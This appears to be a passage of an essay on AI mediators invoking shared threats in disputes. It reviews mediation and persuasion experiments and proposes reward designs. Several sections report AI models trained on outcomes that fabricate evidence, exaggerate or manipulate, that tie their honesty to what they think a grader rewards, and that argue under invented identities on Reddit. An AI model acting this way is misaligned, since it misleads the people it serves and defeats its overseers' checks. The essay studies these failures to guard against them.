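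Money that may vanish is worth less to keep, so even players who calculated only their own gain would attack more, which explains part of the increase. De Dreu and colleagues think solidarity also played a part, because attackers won more often than the 53% predicted for such players. But in the second experiment, where attackers always faced a risk of about 40%, they won only 49.3% of rounds. Better evidence of solidarity comes from groups whose members faced unequal risks. Members with only a 20% risk contributed more to the attack than members of groups in which everyone faced 40%. The danger does seem to have drawn group members together, as Sumner would have expected, but against the other group.

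The team also examined historical disputes between states. In the decade before a dispute, the aggressors' economies and temperatures had on average been more erratic than those of the states they challenged. This is only a correlation, and aggressive states differ from their targets in many other ways.

Players in the game could attack, defend or do nothing, but they could not work with the other side to reduce the risk, as De Dreu and colleagues acknowledge. This is the most important feature of the game for mediation, because it means the experiment shows the effect of a shared hazard without a superordinate goal. A mediator who warns the villages without proposing joint work comes close to recreating the game.

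### Ripeness

Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that the timing of a peace effort matters as well as its terms. A conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate" and see a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can win by escalating, and the deadlock is painful to both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. Seeing a way out means believing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. A catastrophe that is looming, has just happened or was narrowly avoided can sharpen the sense of stalemate by setting a deadline. South Africa's negotiations between 1990 and 1994 began because both sides feared a looming catastrophe, when the casualties alone might not have led them to negotiate.

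Zartman argues that ripeness is necessary for serious talks to begin but does not guarantee that they will begin or succeed. Aceh fits the theory reasonably well. GAM could not win, the government could not keep fighting without losing foreign goodwill and aid, and the Helsinki talks offered a way out. In Sri Lanka, the Tigers thought time was on their side, so they did not believe they were in a stalemate, and the court had blocked the most promising way out.

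Zartman writes that, for the purposes of his theory, the parties are in a painful deadlock if they believe they are, however flimsy the evidence. A manufactured threat could therefore make a conflict ripe for negotiation, just as a real one could. But Zartman also holds that agreements reached under the pressure of pain alone tend to be unstable. During the talks, the parties need to find something that makes a shared future attractive, and a frightening story does not provide that, whether or not it is true.

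### Telling the parties and pressing them

Human mediators do point to dangers, but mostly to the harm done by the conflict itself. In the autumn of 1995, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke wanted the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, to stop fighting and negotiate. Holbrooke's team told Izetbegović that the federation of Bosniaks and Croats had probably conquered as much territory as it was going to. Holbrooke warned him that to go on fighting would be "shooting craps with your nation's destiny".

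Zartman describes this as an attempt to change how Izetbegović saw the war. Izetbegović could check the claim with generals who knew the front line, and was free to conclude that Holbrooke was wrong. By contrast, Zartman cites NATO's bombing of Serb positions the same year as an example of a mediator acting as a "manipulator", who creates the stalemate instead of pointing it out. He warns that acting this way puts the mediator's neutrality, and so its usefulness, at risk.

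A mediator informs the parties about a danger when the danger would exist even if the mediator left, and when they can examine the evidence and still refuse. It pressures them when it creates or controls the danger, or penalizes refusal. The distinction is not always clear. Holbrooke represented a NATO government, so Izetbegović had reason to wonder whether the warning was a forecast or a hint about American support. Ahtisaari's reported condition is just as hard to classify, because telling GAM that the government would never discuss independence would have been information, but threatening to end the talks over it would have been pressure.

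An AI mediator cannot bomb anyone, but it may control much of what the parties know. If belief is enough to make a conflict ripe for negotiation, then a forged survey is the mediator's nearest equivalent to a bombing campaign, except that the villagers would not know about the forgery.

The mediator could instead give the villages a warning like Holbrooke's, with claims they can check. The surveys should show how far the water fell during each of the two failed rounds of talks, and therefore roughly how much further it would fall if talks failed again. The mediator could add that neither village can save its own well by pumping faster, and then propose a metering plan.

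Even an accurate warning can backfire with people who feel wronged. Zartman describes how American pressure during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 gave Iran more reason to hold out, because Iran wanted the United States to admit fault and saw pressure as the opposite of an admission. If one village believes the other has been overpumping for years, it may hear a warning about the wells as a demand that it make sacrifices because of someone else's greed. In that case the mediator would probably do better to ask the other village whether it would acknowledge what it took.

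## What AI mediators have done in experiments

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested an AI mediator on an invented, angry dispute over a basketball jersey. A buyer orders the jersey online for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one and asks for a refund. The seller refuses, saying the buyer misread the listing, and each posts a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, apologises.

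All 164 human disputants played the seller. Each divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most to them, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a deal that delivered it. The buyer was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. In earlier disputes of this kind, talks usually failed when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger, but many human buyers never got angry, so Hale and Gratch used a model to make sure there was conflict to mediate. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. If either walked away, the seller earned no bonus.

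Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human one recruited from the same crowdworking site, and some had an AI. The human and AI mediators had the same instructions to let the two sides settle the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if the talks became hostile, stuck or confused, or if someone made unreasonable demands. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and the larger GPT-5 wrote a message whenever the rating was above seven. Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had given each issue, which real mediators rarely know so exactly.

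| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |

### Calmer messages, but no clear gain in agreements

The differences in impasse rates were not statistically significant. There were too few disputes to show whether an AI mediator reduces or increases impasses. Compared with having no mediator, a rough 95% interval runs from 25 percentage points fewer impasses to 11 points more.

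The evidence on emotion is stronger. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the combined anger, fear and sadness in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages and did not change significantly after the human mediators'. People often calm down after an outburst without help, so Hale and Gratch also had GPT-5 mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, which suggests that the AI's messages caused some of the drop.

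The scores are less reliable. When people rated a sample of 50 messages, their anger ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4.1's (0.58), but their sadness and fear ratings barely correlated with the model's (0.10 and 0.03). The result is therefore mostly about anger, and the difference between the conditions for anger alone fell just short of statistical significance.

The AI mediator also made more specific proposals than human mediators did. In one dispute it offered two packages, one in which the buyer apologised and the seller took down the review and gave 20% store credit, and another in which the buyer returned the jersey for a full refund. A typical human mediator told the parties that both would have to compromise. Specific proposals should help most when the two sides care about different things, because each can give up something it cares less about. In disputes like that, pairs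 with an AI mediator seemed to reach higher joint scores than pairs with a human one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

Hale and Gratch say the main limitation of their experiment is that the buyer was an AI, GPT-4o. A language model may not give way as an angry person would, and half of any joint gain went to GPT-4o. The model also seems to have been unusually hard to reach agreement with. More than half of the disputes failed without a mediator, compared with about one in five when two people argued over the same jersey. The disputants could only type, so the experiment did not test meetings where people can see and hear each other.

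The human mediators were also untrained, so outperforming them may not be hard. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with human buyers and sellers in which 81% of disputes ended in agreement when a novice mediator intervened and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a difference that was not significant. The novices rated their own performance more highly than the buyers and sellers did. Disputes ended in impasse 11% of the time when the novice's decisions about when to intervene roughly matched a language model's, and 29% of the time when they didn't. That gap may reflect the disputes more than the mediators, because in a calm dispute the novice and the model would both stay silent and the parties would probably settle anyway.

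*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) used professional mediators, but only to prepare people for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students talked to a professional or an AI for eight to ten minutes before a simulated dispute between roommates. Both raised the students' trust and their confidence in a good outcome. But the AI put affirming remarks in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. On average, students cared slightly more about the disputed issues after talking to the AI, and less after talking to a professional. Bergen and Kraus took this as a sign that the AI was entrenching people in their positions. In a second study, they rewrote the AI's instructions, and the share of its messages with affirming remarks fell to 16.8%.

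This matters when a mediator invokes a common enemy. The mediator might privately ask each village what it has heard about the bottling company. If the mediator is an AI that agrees with everyone, it could confirm each village's suspicion that the other has been secretly dealing with the company.

### The Habermas Machine

An older system from Google DeepMind looks for a statement that a group can endorse, and leaves any bargaining to others. Its makers called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

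1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings.
4. The participants rank the drafts that did best, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
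5. The system repeats the process with the criticisms added, and the participants vote again.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by giving one member of each of 75 groups that role, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and they had no round of criticism to work from. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis corrected for length.

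The procedure also brought opinions closer together. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the shares on each side of a question widening by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. But opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the drafting and voting may matter more than whether an AI writes the drafts. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, opinions moved on several questions, but not on Brexit.

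Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the machine gave their opinions about that much weight in its first drafts and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that minorities need guaranteed influence in every possible group, not just on average. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warns that the model predicting people's votes may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English. If one village writes less fluently than the other, the system may misjudge what that village's people would accept.

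Some critics object to the goals of AI mediation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against the free discussion he had in mind. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

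Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their mediator does not check facts, which is the most important limitation for a mediator that talks about dangers. It searches for statements the group will endorse. If farmers in both villages have heard that a company plans to take their water, a statement against the company would probably do well in the vote whether or not the company exists. The system would then have spread a false shared threat that no one deliberately invented.

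### Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras online

In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024) studied ethnic groups in a real, violent conflict. In May and June 2022, less than a year after the Taliban took power, they held online discussions among 128 educated, English-speaking Afghans in 32 groups, each with two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. Participants typed under labels that showed their ethnicity but not their names. Each group spent two hours on a proposal about Afghanistan's frozen assets, then three days on a plan to improve informal settlements.

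An AI facilitator took part in 24 of the groups. It followed fixed rules, unlike the mediators in the jersey disputes. It sorted each comment into an issue, an idea, or an argument for or against an idea, and replied with prompts such as "What are the merits of this idea?" It expressed no opinions of its own, and its name and picture identified it as an AI.

The researchers asked participants how close a relationship they would accept with someone from the other ethnic group in their discussion, on a scale from marriage (1) to exclusion from the country (7). In groups with the facilitator, the average fell from 3.04 to 2.78. In groups without one, it rose from 2.50 to 3.00, but this rise was not statistically significant. On a five-point scale, anxiety about mixing with the other group fell from 1.34 to 1.17 in groups with the facilitator and stayed at 1.20 in groups without one.

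The facilitator seems to have helped, but the result is fragile. The groups without it started out less prejudiced, and about two-thirds of the difference in prejudice comes from those groups becoming more prejudiced. There were only eight such groups, so one or two bad-tempered conversations could have produced much of the difference. Three versions of the facilitator, which prompted for different kinds of comment, did about equally well.

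The first task was the closest thing in these experiments to a shared external threat. Foreign governments were withholding Afghanistan's reserves, which hurt Afghans of every ethnicity, and all 32 groups worked on the problem together. Without a facilitator, this did not reduce prejudice. This is only weak evidence, because Sahab and colleagues chose the topic for its familiarity and did not measure whether anyone felt threatened. But it is consistent with the evidence from Sri Lanka that a common misfortune does little unless something helps the two sides work on it.

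### Israelis, Palestinians and AI in peace work

An even simpler system produced encouraging results some years earlier. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues paired 48 Hebrew speakers with 48 Arabic speakers at the University of Haifa. The partners sat in separate rooms and together made a comic strip about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from ready-made pictures and phrases, which each saw in their own language. An automated mediator tracked how confrontational the story was. If the partners were avoiding the conflict, it asked them to show their points of view. Once the story had become heated, it asked for ideas about resolving the conflict.

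Anger at the other side fell by about as much with the automated mediator as with trained human ones, but willingness to compromise did not change with either. Zancanaro and colleagues had no unmediated pairs for comparison, because such pairs could not finish a story in pilot sessions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making a comic together. Participants trusted the human mediators more, rating them 5.15 on a six-point scale against 4.44 for the automated one, although they did not know which kind they had. Three-quarters of those with the automated mediator thought it was a person.

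In live peace work, AI mostly assists human mediators. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza met online, first in three separate groups and then together. They answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. One of the two ranking methods scored each answer by its support in whichever group liked it least, so a large group could not outvote a small one.

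GPT-4 models then turned the best-supported answers into clear statements, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Human experts reviewed the drafts before a final vote. The process produced ten joint statements, including demands to world leaders, each supported by at least 84% of participants on every side. Konya and colleagues call the work a case study. It had no control group, and peacebuilders are more willing to agree than most people in a war.

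The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the same platform since 2020, some in support of official negotiations such as the Libyan ceasefire talks. Systems for settling everyday disputes online work in a similar way. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes an Indian service, SAMA, that analyses cases, predicts outcomes and suggests settlements, and a Dutch one, Rechtwijzer, that looked for points of agreement in what each side said it wanted. It argues that a mediator also has to know a community's people and customs, and that most AI systems use only what the parties say in the discussion. An AI mediator that has not been told which village head is related to the company's agent could do a lot of harm by saying something true about the company.

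### What the mediators say

These systems mostly summarise what people have said, ask them to clarify it, and propose statements or exchanges that both sides might accept. In the aquifer dispute, a mediator could set out each village's claims in words that the village accepts, ask what each needs the water for and in which months, and suggest that the village with the later harvest pump later in the year in return for paying more towards a pipeline.

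Language models do not always mediate well. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) compared their replies to online quarrels with those of human mediators, and found that the models wrote longer, less readable messages and asked fewer questions. *ProMediConv* (2026), a test based on 972 Chinese legal cases, found that current models still have limitations in handling complex disputes. *SoCRATES* (2026), another test, also uses language models as the disputants, so it cannot show how real people would respond.

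All of these moves rely on information that the parties supply, so the villagers can correct a wrong summary or turn down a bad exchange. A warning about the wells, however, adds a claim about the outside world that the villagers may be unable to judge. Good results with summaries and trade-offs therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI mediator should warn people of a danger. Research on AI persuasion is more relevant, but it mostly involves people who are not in a dispute with each other.

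Two recent experiments come closer, by using AI to change how one group sees another. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, 658 non-Latino white Americans talked with GPT-4o for five rounds. When it described Latino immigrants as fellow Americans, or as both American and Latin American, participants became less inclined to think of them as a separate group. They said they were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but their behaviour did not change significantly. In *GroupEnvoy* (2026), an AI agent voiced the other group's views while participants worked towards a goal they shared with that group. Attitudes improved, but not significantly more than when participants read the same views in a document. Neither experiment used a threat or had the two sides negotiate.

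### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of an AI mediator that appeals to a shared threat. Such a test is feasible, and the aquifer dispute could serve as the scenario. Each dispute would have a person on each side, ideally from real groups that distrust each other, and real money would depend on how much water each village secured and how long the wells lasted. Both people would have the surveys and the register of water rights in their files, so the experiment would vary only what the mediator said about them. In every arm, the mediator would summarise, clarify and propose exchanges. The arms would differ in what it added:

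| Arm | What the mediator adds | What the arm helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mediation | Nothing | The baseline |
| Neutral fact | A true and striking fact about the valley that involves no danger | Whether any interesting news would have the same effect |
| Hazard | An accurate warning that both wells will fail | The effect of a shared hazard |
| Hazard with joint work | The same warning and a plan for shared metering | Whether a warning needs a joint task, as Sherif's work suggests |
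| Common enemy | An accurate warning about the bottling company | Whether an enemy unites people more than a hazard does |
| Overstated hazard | A claim that the wells will be dry by summer | What exaggeration adds, and what it costs |

The neutral fact matters because, in the experiments by Flade and colleagues, a conversation about terrorism may have distracted people from the speakers simply by being more gripping. A group with no mediator would show whether AI mediation helps at all, but the experiment can measure the effect of a warning without one.

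The researchers should record whether the two sides reach an agreement and what each side gets, because a true warning can push the village with the shallower well into a bad deal that still counts as a success. They could use the guessing task from Jahani and colleagues to see whether each side still learns from the other's pumping figures. They should also ask each side how it feels about the other and how much it trusts the mediator.

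Researchers would also need to measure attitudes to the company in every arm, before and after the talks. Sherif objected that common enemies lead to larger conflicts, and an experiment that covered only the two villages would miss this. Participants could divide a sum of money between the company's local workers and a charity, say whether they would let the company present its case, and decide whether to pay for a penalty against it. If the common-enemy arm produced more agreements but also more willingness to punish the company's workers, the mediator would have shifted some of the hostility onto them.

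After about six weeks, the same pairs should return to negotiate over a new problem, such as who pays for repairs. Beforehand, the researchers would tell half of the pairs in the common-enemy arm that the company has withdrawn its application. If Simmel was right, those pairs should cooperate less than the pairs who still face the company. In the overstated arm, half of the pairs would first see a reminder of the surveys' findings about the date. That would show whether people who discover an exaggeration still keep their agreement and would accept the same mediator again.

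To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failed talks from 50% to 40%, the experiment would need nearly 400 disputes in each arm, or about 4,700 people across all six arms, and more if some did not return. Tessler and colleagues recruited more people than that. A smaller first version could keep only the standard, neutral-fact, hazard and common-enemy arms, which involve no deception. The overstated arm would mislead participants about an invented valley, so they should agree beforehand to take part in a simulation where some information may be false, and be told the truth at the end. Nobody should run that arm with two real villages that are short of water.

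## Persuasive AI and false claims

An AI mediator could learn to exaggerate a shared threat, for example by warning that the wells will be dry by summer, without anyone telling it to. This could happen if its developer trained it by rewarding agreements, and exaggerated warnings produced more agreements than accurate ones. Whether this is likely depends on how much exaggeration raises the chance of an agreement, how often someone catches it, and how large the penalty is when they do.

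### When exaggeration pays

Suppose that honest mediation settles 50% of disputes and overstating the danger settles 60% (both figures are invented). If the developer gives the system one point for each settlement and nothing for anything else, honest mediation averages 0.50 points per dispute and overstatement averages 0.60, so training pushes the system towards overstatement.

Now suppose the developer checks transcripts, catches an overstatement with probability d, and deducts L points for each one caught. Overstating then earns 0.60 − d × L points on average, which is more than honesty earns as long as d × L is below 0.10. If the developer catches one overstatement in twenty (d = 0.05), the penalty has to exceed two points, the value of two settlements, for honesty to earn more. If the developer catches half, the penalty only has to exceed 0.2 points.

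If the checks also mistakenly flag 3% of honest warnings, the system loses points for honesty too, and the penalty has to exceed the reward for five settlements. A penalty that large might teach the system never to mention the wells. A claim that the wells will be "dry by summer" also can't be shown false until summer, long after the system has earned its point.

The ten-point gap is the weakest part of the example. Nobody seems to have measured whether overstating a shared danger settles more disputes. If it doesn't, rewarding an AI mediator for settlements gives it no reason to overstate the danger. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that argue about politics.

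### More claims, fewer of them accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in early 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation, and control groups had no persuasive conversation. Across conditions, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 percentage points. When the team contacted some of the participants who had talked with GPT-4o a month later, about 40% of the effect remained.

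The team varied the models, their training and their instructions, then used an AI fact-checker to rate more than 466,000 factual claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, same size, different later training | +3.5 | Down 12.5 points |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
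| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | Down from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 | Up among models with the same later training |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | +0.4 | No separate figure |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | Up 4.9 points |

The second row is the closest to a mediator that learns to produce agreement. Its loss of accuracy was small, but the losses added up. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

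The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. The number of claims best predicted persuasion, and inaccurate ones added nothing once the analysis accounted for the total. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the falsehoods look more like a by-product of models making more claims than they could get right than like a technique that worked. A mediator with this fault would mislead the villagers without producing any more settlements.

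### Persuading with accurate facts

A newer model avoided most of this loss. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, the same instruction to argue with facts and had it talk to 1,500 UK adults about 60 of the same issues. Support for the policy under discussion rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw no disclosure about the chatbot. The model made nearly three times as many claims per message as the earlier models had on average, and 95.7% of its 12,681 claims passed the same fact-check.

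The 12.6 points are not directly comparable with the earlier results, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which persuasion had worked well and had no group that skipped the conversation. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people while getting nearly all its facts right. A developer therefore has little excuse for treating false claims as necessary for an effective mediator.

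However, settling a dispute takes more than changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a real petition, but the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. How much people learned was linked to how much their opinions changed, but not to what they did. A mediator might convince both villages that the wells are failing and still not get them to sign an agreement. If its reward depends on signatures, it may then use methods other than giving accurate information.

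Accurate statements can also mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate arguments, the model raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, but still lowered it by 11.0, nearly as much as before, when it argued against.

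The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for anyone who hopes to police a mediator by fact-checking it. The model could still promote a theory by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the aquifer dispute, the mediator could truthfully say that the water fell four metres last August and omit that it rose again over the winter. The villagers would expect dry wells by summer, and a fact-checker would find no false statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that persuaders who made misleading statements were more likely to succeed, although this is only a correlation.

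The share of false claims also depends heavily on which company's model does the mediating. When Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. The figure was 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Fear and blame

The main evidence on appeals to fear comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence their views on public policy, investments or food supplements. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

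In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the first kind contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of replies from the second kind, which had not been told to manipulate. The most common tactics in both included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means casting some group as alien or bad.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned someone. These correlations are weak evidence, since a model may resort to fear when someone is already resisting, and the team did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. But if maligning people does work better than appealing to fear, a mediator trained for agreement may be more likely to vilify the bottling company than to exaggerate the drought, which would be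 worse given Sherif's objection to common enemies.

### What happens when only results count

In all of these experiments, someone had told the model to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studied the drift itself using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Small language models acted as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. It was supposed to rely on a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything it made up. Its reward was essentially how much the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt rose.

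At the start of training, the AI prosecutors made up about one claim per trial when facing a stubborn juror. After 100 rounds, they made up more than six. They also made up more claims in tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. The models became worse at recognising that made-up claims were false, so some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deceit. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated markets, where training models to increase sales raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

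The jurors and customers in these experiments were models. Made-up evidence was associated with larger changes in belief among the simulated jurors, whereas inaccurate claims did not seem to sway Hackenburg's human participants any further. Simulated people may be easier to fool. A developer would be tempted to train a mediator on simulated villagers because they cost much less than real ones. The mediator could then learn to exaggerate even if exaggeration does not help real people agree.

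Penalties might not produce honesty either, if the system learns to please whoever is scoring it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

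A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. These were coding tasks, and a released model would normally have had safety training. But a mediator with the same tendency would respond to how likely it thinks it is to be caught, even if it is wrong. It might describe the wells accurately in test disputes and overstate the danger in a village hall where it expects no one to check.

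### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

People may not notice when an AI misleads them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The accounts did not disclose that they were AI and argued under invented identities.

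According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, the system drafted 16 replies to each post and a language model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. Some replies used only the post. Others also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

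The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that users had not since deleted. The personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for direct replies by ordinary users. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. This rate is presumably lower because the total includes follow-up comments and deleted posts. The 3% is easy to beat because it covers every casual reply, but the generic and personalised replies also did better than about 96% of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

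According to the researchers, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before it went out, but neither safeguard stopped the comments that used invented identities. A developer's checks on a mediator could fail in the same way if reviewers look for abusive language and approve friendly exaggerations.

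The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after they had collected their data. The moderators said they would have refused permission and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and that its chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The university said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. Nobody appears to have asked the people who had awarded deltas whether they still held their new opinions. That would be the most important thing to know for the villages, because an agreement has to hold after people learn how the mediator obtained it.

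### Rewards that do not favour exaggeration

The number of settlements is a poor target for an AI mediator, even when nobody lies, because it counts an agreement the same whether or not the parties are satisfied with it. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real disputes. When the simulated parties were accommodating, they scored 75.5 for consensus but only 53.4 for satisfaction.

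The simplest fix is to cancel the point for any settlement that followed an overstatement. With the invented figures from before, overstating would then earn 0.60 × (1 − d), where d is the share of overstatements the checks catch. That is below 0.50 only if the checks catch more than one overstatement in six, so cancelling points is not enough if the checks catch one in twenty.

In a stronger intervention, Wei and colleagues had a model audit every training trial and deducted 0.3 points from the prosecutor for each kind of misconduct it found. The most the prosecutor could gain from a stubborn juror was 0.9 points. The penalty cut misconduct by more than half, and by 60% to 72% when the prosecutor had first learned from examples without misconduct from a better model. It reduced coercion more than distortion, and it left prosecutors less persuasive than those trained for results alone. Describing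 the forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. Teaching the models to spot fabrications made them very good at it but hardly changed how often they fabricated.

A developer could instead stop rewarding settlements and reward each side's accurate understanding. In training disputes, the developer knows the survey results. After the talks, each side would say when it expects the wells to fail, and the mediator would score well if both answers fell within the surveys' range. The mediator would then lose points for overstating the danger and for the misleading, though literally true, remark about last August. It could still earn points for summaries that each side accepts as fair, and it would score the same whether the informed sides agreed or refused to settle.

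This target works only where the facts are known, and simulated villagers may misunderstand things that real ones would not. A mediator that has learned to please its grader might also behave differently after training. The developer should therefore keep running the same test on a sample of real disputes, with the parties' consent.

The villagers should know what the system's training rewarded. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, as 98% of people without the label had already realised it was one. Telling people what it was trying to do, and showing them its instructions, cut its effect from about 13 points to 6.3. Those instructions included an order to hide its purpose, which may explain part of the drop. But nearly all of its claims were accurate, so the disclosure also made people less responsive to true information. If a mediator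 has to disclose that its training rewarded settlements, the villagers may discount even an accurate warning about their wells.

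## What mediators' codes, EU law and AI developers' rules require

There appear to be no rules specifically for AI mediators that invoke a shared threat. But professional codes for human mediators, the European Union's AI Act and the rules AI developers publish for their own models all bear on what an AI mediator may say. All three count against telling two villages that an imaginary company wants their water, some more strongly than others. They give much less guidance on a true warning that frightens people or turns them against someone outside the dispute.

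### What human mediators may say

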